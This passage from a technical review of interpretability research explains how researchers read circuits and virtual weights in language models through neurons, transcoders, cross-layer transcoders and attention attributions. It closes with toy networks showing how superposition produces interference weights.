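All this work assumes that learned features are better units than neurons. The greater-than comparison supports that assumption, but it ranked neurons only by how much their activity varied. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage, usually by measuring the MLP's output, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. The neurons' activations before that matrix are more natural to measure, because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately.

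They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with pairs such as "The parents" (are) and "The parent" (is). For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to rank the units and 40 others to test the circuit. In the test, they fixed every unit outside the circuit at its average activation and measured how much of the score difference between the two verb forms remained. Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar performance. SAE circuits were somewhat smaller than the neuron circuits until the team switched to a ranking method called RelP, which treats the nonlinear steps as fixed at their values for the current input and then traces contributions backwards. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly the full score difference, and removing them left almost none. The numerical comparison did not include transcoders.

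A circuit with few neurons may still have many connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to recover more than 80% of the score difference, which is far too many to read one by one. The connection strengths are also not fixed weights, because they come from tracing particular inputs.

The method found 257 neurons for the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. The team picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Scaling a group's activity up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state. Individual neurons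 can thus have a clear role, but Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Transcoder features that copy a neuron

If neurons can do this well, a transcoder may partly be relearning them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) checked this in 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Each neuron in these models takes two readings of the residual stream, passes one through a nonlinearity, and multiplies the two, so its activation can be positive or negative. The paper counts the positive and negative sides as separate units. A strongly active unit responds approximately to one direction, the sum or the difference of the neuron's two input vectors. Each unit therefore has an encoder and a decoder vector, like a transcoder feature.

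They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if both its vectors point in nearly the same direction as those of a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Such features are rare in early layers. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, they made up from 5.9% of the transcoder's features in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest. Because they are active much more often than other features, they accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of all feature activations there. They also made up at least 40% of the nodes in the late part of attribution graphs for every transcoder except one, for which the share was about 38%.

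Several tests suggest that the neuron features are also the ones most closely tied to the original MLP. One test compares Jacobians, the tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The similarity was the same using the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 using all the other features together.

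Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Of about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. Of a million features, only 22,000 had a match, and 10,500 of these were neuron features. Retraining would therefore change most of the rows and columns in a table of virtual weights.

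The encoder's starting directions also affect which features a transcoder learns. With one common training method, the encoder vectors of the other features stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, while the neuron features moved away completely. With another method, most active features of both kinds moved a good deal. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at the neurons' directions rather than at random, the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss sooner. Transcoders that fit the MLP about equally well can therefore have quite different features.

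Even when two features each closely match a neuron, the virtual weight between them can differ from the weight between the neurons, particularly when that weight is small. The match is only partial, since a cosine similarity of 0.7 means that about half of a vector's squared length lies along the neuron's direction.

### Features that do combine neurons

The same study also contains evidence in favour of learned features. Neurons and transcoder features were about equally interpretable when judged by their strongest activations, but neurons were less interpretable when weaker activations were included. Transcoders also reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately. But the most active neurons, combined with a trained linear correction, gave predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs may therefore have little effect on the model's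 behaviour.

Transcoders have the clearest advantage over neurons in detecting fixed pairs of words. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a unit that detects each of 1,500 such pairs, then checked whether the text that activated the unit most strongly contained the pair. It did for 75.6% of pairs with transcoder features and for almost none with neurons. A neuron's activation could still help predict whether a pair was present, but no single neuron was specific to that pair.

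In another case, Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red". It used three neurons in layer 22, each of which also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder had features specific to red, each combining two to four neurons. On the texts where such a feature was active, the activations of its neuron formed a cluster separate from the neuron's other uses. Here the learned feature appears to separate meanings that the neurons mix. Shabalin and Piotrowski remain unsure how far the model itself represents the colour and the word pairs as distinct features. Their Jacobian tests cover only small changes in dense models with one transcoder per layer.

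## Claude 3.5 Haiku: prompt-independent weights among millions of features

Golimblevskaia and colleagues found spurious connections in transcoders with 16,384 features per layer. The cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) in *Circuit Tracing* are much larger, so one would expect them to have more such connections. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for two Anthropic models, the 18-layer research model from the basketball example and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The largest CLT for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Most of the paper is about attribution graphs for single prompts, but in the section "Global Weights" the team tried to read the connections that stay the same on every prompt.

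### Adding up the decoders

A feature in an ordinary transcoder has one decoder vector, because it writes to one layer. A CLT feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. Suppose the source *s* is in layer 3 and the target *t* is in layer 6. By the time *t* reads the residual stream, *s* has contributed to the MLP outputs of layers 3, 4 and 5, and the stream contains the sum of all three contributions. The virtual weight is therefore:

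V(s → t) = (d₃ + d₄ + d₅) · e

Here d₃, d₄ and d₅ are the decoder vectors of *s* for those layers, and e is the encoder vector of *t*. In general, the sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target. If the inner products of d₃, d₄ and d₅ with e are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, the virtual weight is 0.6. A target in layer 5 with the same encoder vector would have a weight of 0.8, because *s* would not yet have written to layer 5.

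The virtual weight covers only one of the three kinds of path by which *s* can influence *t*:

- On a residual-direct path, which the virtual weight covers, *s* writes to the stream and *t* reads the result at the same token.
- On an attention-direct path, one or more attention heads transform what *s* wrote and carry it to *t*, usually at a later token.
- On an indirect path, *s* changes the activation of other features, which then act on *t*.

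An edge in an attribution graph is the sum of the residual-direct and attention-direct contributions. Indirect influence appears as a chain of edges.

### The "say a game name" feature

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a feature in layer 13 of the 18-layer model that makes the model more likely to name a game. They listed the 20 earlier and 20 later features with which it has the largest virtual weights, positive or negative. Two of the later features also promote the names of games. The others include features for car design, peptides, oil refinement, weather prediction and base64-encoded text. Among the 20 earlier features, the team could not say what nine respond to, and the rest include features for chemical compounds, laws and economics. Someone with only this list would be unlikely to guess that the feature relates to games.

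One would expect this from interference, because when millions of features share one residual stream, some of the accidental weights will be large. Such a weight has no effect if the two features are never active together.

To find out how common such pairs are, the team took 1,000 features, spread evenly over the layers, from the pruned attribution graphs for addition prompts. They computed all the virtual weights into and out of these features, then checked whether each pair of features was ever active together on about 150 million tokens of the CLT's training data. Most of the weights were small. In many size ranges among the smallest weights, fewer than 10% of pairs were ever active together. More surprisingly, a significant proportion of pairs were never active together even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, the largest one in a million. In a CLT with 10 million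 features, 1,000 features have up to 10 billion connections, so this top group would contain about 10,000.

Ameisen and colleagues say this result suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because two features that were never active together in 150 million tokens might be active together in other text. Negative weights are harder to interpret. If the source strongly suppresses the target, the two will rarely be active together because the connection works.

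### Correcting for co-activation

One way to remove interference is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. Let aᵢ be the activation of a source *i*, aⱼ that of a target *j*, and E the average over all tokens in a sample. On a single token, *i* contributes aᵢ × Vᵢⱼ to the input of *j*. This contribution has an effect only if *j* is active, so Ameisen and colleagues count it as zero on all other tokens. Averaging gives the expected residual attribution (ERA):

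ERAᵢⱼ = E[1(aⱼ > 0) × aᵢ] × Vᵢⱼ

The term 1(aⱼ > 0) equals 1 when *j* is active and 0 otherwise. Since Vᵢⱼ is the same on every token, it factors out of the average. ERA is roughly the strength the connection would have in an average attribution graph, leaving out attention. Dunefsky and colleagues had already computed a similar quantity.

ERA gives the same importance to a token on which *j* is barely active as to one on which it is strongly active. Weak activations often have little to do with the feature's main meaning. The target-weighted version (TWERA) therefore counts each token in proportion to the activation of *j*:

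TWERAᵢⱼ = (E[aⱼ × aᵢ] / E[aⱼ]) × Vᵢⱼ

An invented example shows the difference. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, a game-naming feature T has an activation of 2 on 40 tokens where a game's name comes next, and 0.5 on 40 tokens where it does not. Its average activation is (80 + 20) / 1,000 = 0.1. An oil-refinement feature has a virtual weight of 3 to T and an activation of 1 on five of the tokens where T's activation is 0.5. A board-game feature has a virtual weight of 0.3 to T and an activation of 1 on all 40 tokens where T's activation is 2.

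For the oil feature, ERA is 5/1,000 × 3 = 0.015. To get TWERA, one first averages the product of the two activations, which gives 5 × 1 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.0025, then divides by 0.1 and multiplies by 3. The same steps for the board-game feature complete the table:

| Source | Virtual weight to T | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil refinement | 3 | 0.015 | 0.075 |
| Board games | 0.3 | 0.012 | 0.24 |

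The oil feature has ten times the virtual weight of the board-game feature. ERA nearly removes this gap, and TWERA puts the board-game feature well ahead. If the oil feature were never active together with T, both of its corrected values would be zero.

When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of the real game feature by TWERA, the list became much easier to understand. It now included later features for Texas Hold'em, billiards, sudoku, blackjack and ping-pong, and earlier features for board games, card games, explanations of rules and the word "play".

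### Objections to the corrected weights

Ameisen and colleagues note that many connections with a high TWERA have an extremely small virtual weight. The correction therefore makes some weak connections look important, as well as removing large accidental ones. In the example above, suppose that a feature for capitalised words has a virtual weight of 0.05 to T and is active with strength 2 whenever T is active. Its virtual weight is 60 times smaller than the oil feature's, but its TWERA is 0.1, which is higher than the oil feature's and is due almost entirely to co-activation.

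A source can score highly without a special relation to the target. If the activations of *i* and *j* are independent, the formula reduces to E[aᵢ] × Vᵢⱼ, so sources that are often active tend to score higher. This may explain part of the corrected list for the game feature. Eight of its 20 earlier features respond to capitalised words or to common tokens such as "of", "in" and the comma. They could be real inputs, since names often follow words like "of", but TWERA cannot show whether they are. Co-activation alone can also make a list look sensible, because features for related topics tend to be active in the same texts whether or not one affects the other.

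Neither correction handles inhibition well. Haiku has features that lead it to say it cannot answer, and features for people it knows about suppress them. This suppression lets the model answer a question about Michael Jordan, but the "can't answer" features stay active for the invented name "Michael Batkin". If the suppression always worked completely, the two kinds of feature would never be active together, so ERA and TWERA would both be zero for one of the most important connections in the circuit. Attribution graphs can also miss such connections because they omit inactive features. The team worked around this by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, but that requires knowing what to look for.

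The corrected weights also depend on a sample of text, so TWERA would change if the sample were computer code instead of web text. A connection drops out if its two features are never active together in the sample, even if an unusual prompt could activate both. Covering such prompts was the main reason for wanting weights. Whether these corrections find the intended connections can be tested directly in a toy network where those connections are known. Turner, Wu and Batson later used a measure based on the model's output instead of co-activation alone.

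### How the models add two numbers

The other way to reduce interference is to study fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition, using all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with both numbers from 0 to 99. Haiku answers every one correctly, and the 18-layer model answers 98.6% correctly. For each feature active on the "=" token, the team plotted its activation on a 100-by-100 grid with one cell per prompt. The grid completely describes the feature's behaviour on these prompts, so the team didn't have to guess its meaning from examples.

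Most of the important features fall into three groups. An "add" feature responds to one of the two numbers, such as one ending in 9, and appears as stripes on the grid. A lookup-table feature responds to a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and appears as a pattern of separate points. A sum feature responds to a property of the result, such as a sum ending in 5, and appears as diagonal lines.

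The lookup-table features are necessary because a feature that only adds an input from each number cannot respond to every pair that sums to 5 without also responding to other pairs. Suppose such a feature receives an amount u(a) from the first number and v(b) from the second, and is active if the total is positive. It must be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so u(1) + v(4) and u(2) + v(3) are both positive, and so is their sum. The same four amounts make up u(1) + v(3) and u(2) + v(4), so at least one of these totals must also be positive, and the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. An intermediate layer of features for particular combinations allows a later feature to respond only to the right pairs.

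On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's attribution graph has separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the answer. On the last-digit path, features for 6 and 9 lead to a lookup-table feature for that pair, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. On other paths, features for the approximate values of the two numbers lead to a feature for sums near 92. These two sum features together activate a feature for sums ending in 95, which raises the score of the correct answer.

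Interventions mostly confirmed this structure. Suppressing the features for the final 6 weakened the last-digit path but left the path for the approximate size mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that the same reasoning would predict, so the explanation is not exact.

### From one sum to all of them

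To see whether these connections were part of a more general circuit, Ameisen and colleagues took the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts and looked at the virtual weights among them, without adjusting for co-activation. In Haiku, the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 also feeds features for sums ending in 15, 25, 35 and so on. The feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds lookup-table features for other digits combined with 9. The feature for sums ending in 5 receives input from features for other pairs whose sum ends in 5, such as 8 and 7 or 4 and 1. The graph for 36 + 59 contains one part of a larger table, and anyone can check the other entries with simple arithmetic.

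For the 18-layer model, the team published an interactive map of the weights among 2,931 features that are prominent on these prompts. They judge that most connections in the addition circuit can be interpreted from the grids of the two features they link. "Add" features connect to lookup-table features, which connect to sum features, and many features also act on the output directly. Almost no features represent the whole answer until the last layers.

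Much of this clarity seems to come from the choice of domain. The "say a game name" feature belongs to the same 18-layer model, but its largest weights were mostly unintelligible. The weights among the addition features are the same kind of virtual weight, without any correction, but the team looked at different features and knew more precisely what each one does. A set of 2,931 features has at most about 4.3 million pairs in which one can act on the other, compared with about 50 trillion for 10 million features. Because the selected features all take part in addition, far fewer of the remaining connections lead to unrelated topics.

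The exact grids also matter because the team made many mistakes when they labelled these features from ordinary text. For instance, they mistook a lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 for a feature for sums ending in 5, because of the numbers that followed it in the text. With the wrong label, the connection from this feature to the real sum feature would have looked like one sum feature activating another. They expect such errors to be worse for topics like refusal, where features may differ slightly in meaning and nobody can list every possible input.

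Unlike TWERA, restricting the domain leaves the sign and size of each weight unchanged. It can also keep an inhibitory connection between two addition features that are never active together, as long as each is active on at least 10 prompts. But the resulting map covers only addition, so it omits its features' other connections and cannot show what those features do outside addition.

Even for addition, dividing the computation into other units might give a different diagram. Ameisen and colleagues compare their result with that of Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that models represent numbers in a small space that tracks size and remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only this space preserves much of the performance on addition. Some CLT features look like thresholded versions of the repeating patterns in this space. Ameisen and colleagues therefore allow that their features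 may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some of the less important, roughly periodic features may be artefacts.

### Why most global connections stayed hard to read

Outside addition, Ameisen and colleagues report some success with refusals. Haiku has general features for harmful requests, and in the global weights these receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm. For the most part, though, the researchers found the connections "rather difficult to understand", and they give interference as one of the two main reasons.

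The same problem affects the weights from features to output tokens. One feature clearly promotes the answer "15", but the tokens it promotes most also include "duty", "temper" and "gag". This rarely does harm, because "duty" is so unlikely when the feature is active that a somewhat higher score still does not make it the next word. Someone reading only the weights sees the strong connection but not how unlikely the word is in that context.

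Features can also be narrower than the concept a researcher is looking for. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. In the smallest CLT, one feature was active on six of the prompts. In the largest, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt. A person can group similar features by hand in an attribution graph, but in a global table a single rule about "during" would be spread over many rows, with more rows for a larger CLT.

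### Connections through attention

The other main reason is that virtual weights leave out attention. They describe only what happens at a single token, but much of what a language model does depends on moving information between tokens. As in GPT-2, one can compute another fixed weight for each attention head from its output-value (OV) matrix, which determines what the head carries from one token to another.

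Ameisen and colleagues compare these weights to the grids in a convolutional network such as InceptionV1, which have one weight for each relative position. But where an attention head attends depends on the prompt, so its OV weights do not determine when the connection will be used.

Information can also pass through several heads in a row. Suppose a model has 10 heads per layer and two features are five layers apart. At each layer the information can stay in the stream or pass through one of the heads, which gives 11⁵ = 161,051 possible routes, each with its own weight.

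Attribution graphs hold the attention patterns fixed and add up all the paths, so they do not need to separate these routes. Because the patterns are fixed, the graphs cannot explain them. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues found that this omission made the graphs essentially useless for some prompts.

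### QK attributions

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a method for filling this gap. A head decides where to attend by giving each pair of tokens a score. The query token is the one doing the looking, and the key token is the one it might attend to. If q and k are the residual streams at these tokens, the score is qᵀWk, where W is a fixed matrix called the query-key (QK) matrix of the head. Writing each stream as a sum of features splits the score into contributions from pairs:

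contribution of the pair (*i*, *j*) = aᵢ × aⱼ × (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query token, and aⱼ and vⱼ are the same for a feature at the key token. The full score also includes terms for the biases and for whatever the features don't reconstruct. Kamath and colleagues find the heads of interest by calculating how much each head contributes to a given edge in the graph. For each of these heads, they then list the largest contributions to its score.

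In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. The team weakened the features for names of aunts and uncles at the word "Sally", but only in the calculation of where these heads attend. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. The team had to make this change in roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads, perhaps because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

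The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism for answering whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they conflict. The model does not seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the statement. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" in the calculation of where these heads attend, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check statements such as "18+5=23".

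The last factor in the formula, vᵢᵀWvⱼ, does not depend on the prompt. It is a kind of virtual weight for attention, so QK attributions contain the weights needed for a global description. But Kamath and colleagues mostly use them for single prompts, multiplying each weight by two activations. Their one observation about the fixed weights themselves is that they tend to be positive in heads that respond to matches and negative in heads that respond to conflicts. This finding is global, but it describes the overall tendency of a head and does not provide a list of readable connections.

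A complete table would be very large. With 100,000 features at each layer, every head would have 10 billion feature pairs, and because the features overlap, there would probably be interference here too. A QK weight also explains only the attention score. How much a head attends to a token depends on the scores of all the other tokens as well, and many models adjust the calculation for the distance between tokens.

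To include attention without tracing the huge number of routes through several heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer, but the effect of one feature on another through an MLP is no longer linear. They acknowledge that the resulting connections may be highly specific to a prompt. The alternatives they tried, including multi-token transcoders, which replace the attention layers, left larger reconstruction errors.

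### Complete replacement models

OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, instead tries to make attention sparse. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined SAEs and transcoders so that everything passing through the MLPs and the OV matrices was linear, but the attention patterns still depended on the prompt. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention. Lorsa replaces an attention layer with many small units, only a few of them active at a time, to separate behaviours that the original model spreads over several heads. Some of the units are cleaner versions of known types of head, such as those that continue a repeated phrase like "Aunt Sally".

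As a first test of a fully sparse model, He and colleagues replaced both the attention and MLP layers of a two-layer transformer. They recovered the circuit for repeating phrases but did not find more interesting behaviour involving transcoder features, which they attribute to the model's limited abilities. The next step came in February 2026, according to the release notes of OpenMOSS's software package *Llamascopium*, with complete replacement models that combine transcoders and Lorsa units throughout a language model.

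Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate graphs from such a replacement for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Each attention unit has its own node in the graph, and users can see which query and key features, alone or in pairs, most influenced where it attends. Unlike the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, these can therefore include an explanation of the attention pattern.

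These graphs each still describe a single prompt. In principle, replacing attention heads with sparse units could make a global table of weights more manageable, because each unit should have a narrower role than a head. But researchers would still have to determine which of the fixed weights matter, and a unit's effect would still depend on where it attends. Neither QK attributions nor complete replacement models have so far produced a readable set of global weights for a whole language model.

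### Does the CLT compute as the model does?

Even a readable virtual weight is part of the CLT, not the original model, and the CLT's training does not directly reward it for using the same steps as that model. Ameisen and colleagues note that even if the CLT matched the model perfectly on the training data, it could still behave differently on other inputs.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the attribution graphs by removing features from the original model one at a time. On 20 prompts, they compared the effect that the graph predicted each removal would have on another feature with the actual effect. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. This is fairly good evidence for the graphs, but weaker evidence for individual virtual weights. Increasing a source feature adds its decoder vectors to the residual stream, so the target's input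 must change by roughly the amount that the virtual weight predicts. As they point out, such an experiment is nearly certain to confirm a direct connection. It is more informative about whether the change then spreads to further features and to the output as the graph predicts.

Comparing the effects of disturbances in the original and replacement models is a broader test. The effects had similar directions one layer later, with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over later layers, their direction gradually became less accurate, and their size could become very wrong. Larger CLTs reconstruct the MLP outputs better, but they were slightly less faithful in direction and considerably worse in size. The team suspects that the errors in size occur because the replacement model keeps the rescaling of the stream fixed. CLTs and ordinary per-layer transcoders had broadly similar directional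 scores.

All these tests concern the replacement model with its correction terms for each prompt, which Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls a local replacement model. A global diagram built only from virtual weights leaves out these corrections, so the tests do not show how well it would predict the model's behaviour.

Other common scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than nodes that stand for reconstruction errors. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes only through features. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the completeness score was 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders, while the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. *Cross-Layer TopK*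 (2026) introduced a new kind of CLT that had the highest scores of four designs on 100 prompts. Even with 20% fewer active features, it scored higher than one competitor. A higher score means that features account for more of the graph, but a CLT could score well while computing the result differently from the original model. Shabalin and Piotrowski also want disturbing a replacement model to have the same effects as disturbing the original.

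## A toy network: why too many features in too few dimensions give dense weights

Interference was one of the two reasons Ameisen and colleagues gave for being unable to read most of Haiku's global weights. Their features were also imperfect, but better features would make the table only somewhat cleaner, because simple algebra shows that interference can remain even when a network's features are known exactly.

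### A lower limit on interference

Suppose N features pass through d dimensions. The matrix W_down compresses the N feature values into d numbers, and W_up turns those numbers back into N values. The table of virtual weights is the product U = W_up W_down. This N-by-N table has rank at most d, because every row is a weighted sum of the d rows of W_down. A network that only copies its features should have a table with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, which has rank N. If N is larger than d, the network cannot have that table.

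One can also calculate how far off it must be. A matrix of rank d has at most d nonzero singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches space in different directions. Their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries of U. The singular values themselves add up to at least the sum of the diagonal, which is N if every diagonal entry is 1. Splitting a total of N into d equal parts gives the smallest possible sum of squares, d × (N/d)², so:

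Σ Uᵢⱼ² ≥ N²/d

The triangle of three features in two dimensions meets this limit exactly. The formula gives 9/2 = 4.5, and the squares of the table's nine entries (three of 1 and six of −0.5) also add up to 4.5.

For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the squared weights must sum to at least 500. The diagonal accounts for 100, which leaves at least 400 for the other 9,900 entries, so their root-mean-square size is at least 0.20. Making all the weights smaller would not help, because the diagonal would shrink in the same proportion.

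The limit applies only to the total, so all 400 could sit in 400 entries of size 1, with zeros in the other 9,500. Assigning five features to each of the 20 dimensions would produce such a table, but the network cannot tell apart features that point the same way. Opposite directions do less harm, since a ReLU removes negative interference when only one of the two features is active. But at most 2d directions can avoid overlapping positively with one another, which is 40 here, so some positive interference is inevitable with 100 features. A negative bias can cancel it if each entry is small, which favours a dense table of many small weights over a sparse one with a few large ones.

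### Dropping features

A network can avoid interference by representing fewer features. If only *k* features have a diagonal entry of 1 and the rest have zeros throughout, the limit falls to k²/d. For 20 features in 20 dimensions, the limit is 20. The diagonal entries account for all of it, so the interference can be zero, but the network does not represent the other 80 features.

The sparsity of the features mainly determines which option training favours. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features and two dimensions. When features were often active, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and did not represent the others. With sparser features it stored four of them as two opposite pairs, and with still sparser features it stored all five as a pentagon. Elimadi's *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used networks with 100 features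 and 20 dimensions. These networks did not represent most features when each was zero on 70% of inputs or fewer, but represented all of them when each was zero on 98% or more.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, can have a similar effect. In the toy networks of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), moderate weight decay came closest to giving each of the first few features its own dimension and the rest none. Stronger decay also suppressed features that would have fit in the available dimensions. The sparsity of language models' learned features suggests that these models are unlikely to avoid interference this way.

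### Large weights by chance

Random directions in d dimensions have a root-mean-square overlap of 1/√d. For 20 dimensions this is 0.22, only slightly above the minimum of 0.20 for 100 features. The gap shrinks as the number of features grows. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the width of the residual stream in Llama 3 8B, the minimum and the random value are both about 1/64, or 0.016. Training can therefore hardly reduce the typical overlap and can only affect which pairs of features have large overlaps.

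In a space this large, the overlaps of random directions closely follow a normal distribution, in which about 0.0063% of values lie more than four standard deviations from the average. Among a million random directions, about 63 will therefore overlap a given feature by more than 0.0625, positively or negatively, by chance. If the feature also has ten real connections with a weight of 0.05, all ten rank below these 63 in absolute size.

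A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. At 4.9 standard deviations, about one accidental weight per feature remains, or a million in the whole table. The threshold also removes every real weight smaller than about 0.077. Some real connections may be much stronger than that, but the algebra doesn't guarantee it.

### The weights from features to tokens

Researchers suspected interference in a trained language model before they had a toy network to study it in. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and used an SAE to split the neurons' activity into 4,096 features. In a one-layer model, only linear steps and a final rescaling separate these features from the output. The team could therefore calculate the approximate effect of each feature on the score of every token:

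logit weights of feature *i* = dᵢ × W_out × L × W_unembed

Here dᵢ is the feature's decoder vector, W_out is the output matrix of the MLP, L is a linear approximation of the rescaling, and W_unembed converts the residual stream into token scores.

One feature responds to Arabic script. Most of its logit weights cluster around zero, but a small second group lies far above zero. These are the weights for Arabic characters and the pieces the model builds them from. A Hebrew feature has a similar pattern. For a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, the two groups overlap.

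In a second transformer, trained from a different random seed, the feature that best matched the Arabic feature was active on nearly the same text, with a correlation of 0.91, but the correlation between the two features' logit weights was only 0.23. Both features strongly promoted Arabic tokens, but their weights for the tokens in the hump differed. For a pair of features for citations of the journal *PLOS ONE*, the activations had a correlation of 0.98, yet the logit weights were negatively correlated. Only the full stop that comes next in such citations had a high weight in both.

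Bricken and colleagues called the hump "weight interference" and suggested that the model would do better with zeros there, but that superposition makes them impossible. They also suggested that many of these weights may hardly matter because the tokens are already implausible, as Ameisen and colleagues later found with "duty". Both ideas fit the data, but nobody knew which weights should have been zero, so the team could not check whether the hump was interference.

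### Networks with a known circuit

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah and colleagues looked for the same patterns in networks where the right answer is known. They call the work very preliminary and ask readers to treat it like early results that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

Their first network compresses 100 features, each active on 2% of inputs, into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. As with the triangle, the intended circuit connects each feature only to its own copy, so 100 of the 10,000 virtual weights are real. For each weight, the team measured ΔL, the increase in the network's loss (its average error) when they set that weight alone to zero. A positive value means the weight was useful. A histogram of the weights, coloured by ΔL, looked much like the logit weights of the Hebrew feature.

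The team also trained a second network from another seed. As expected, the real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The team had stopped training early because this matched the language model better. In fully trained networks, the real weights agreed perfectly between seeds, and the interference became more orderly but still differed between networks.

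Interference can be both orderly and large. When Olah and colleagues made features active on 25% of inputs, a fully trained network arranged them in pentagons. Features in the same pentagon are 72 or 144 degrees apart, so the interference between them is 0.31 or −0.81. The second value is nearly as large in magnitude as a real weight.

Another of their experiments used two sets of 100 features, and the two sets were never active at the same time. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense because interference between two features does no damage if they never occur together. The result also fits the large but unused weights that Ameisen and colleagues found in their CLT.

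In the first network, the real weights are easy to spot because they are much larger than the others. To imitate the harder base64 case, Olah and colleagues trained a network to compute y = ReLU(Ax + v), where v is −0.1 for every output and A is a 128-by-128 matrix of intended connections. A has eight 16-by-16 blocks along its diagonal. About 10% of the entries in each block are random numbers between 0 and 1, and all the remaining entries of A are zero. This leaves about 205 real connections among 16,384 virtual weights. The network has to pass all 128 features through 16 dimensions, and each feature is active on 30% of inputs.

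Real and interference weights now overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them. Some of this overlap comes from the design, since the intended connections can be arbitrarily weak. The team had to search for settings that produced the pattern, and the pattern did not last when they trained the network to convergence. Under other settings, training from the two seeds often produced the same arrangement, or two arrangements that differed in an all-or-nothing way. The experiment shows that interference can produce an overlap like that of the base64 feature, but not that it did so in the language model.

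Bricken and colleagues explained the small base64 weights differently. The token "fr" can be part of a base64 string, but it is also an abbreviation for French. The model already gives such a token some probability for other reasons. On this account, some real weights are small because the base64 feature has to raise that probability only modestly.

Comparing two networks trained from different seeds could identify real weights when the circuit is unknown, but only if the networks have different interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that correlations in the training data constrain how a network arranges its features, so networks trained on similar data develop similar interference. Some accidental weights could therefore appear in both networks and look real.

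### Two definitions of interference

So far "interference" has meant any weight outside the intended circuit. Olah and colleagues consider two ways to make this precise. Under the first definition, every observed weight is the sum of an ideal weight and an interference part:

Uᵢⱼ = ideal weightᵢⱼ + interferenceᵢⱼ

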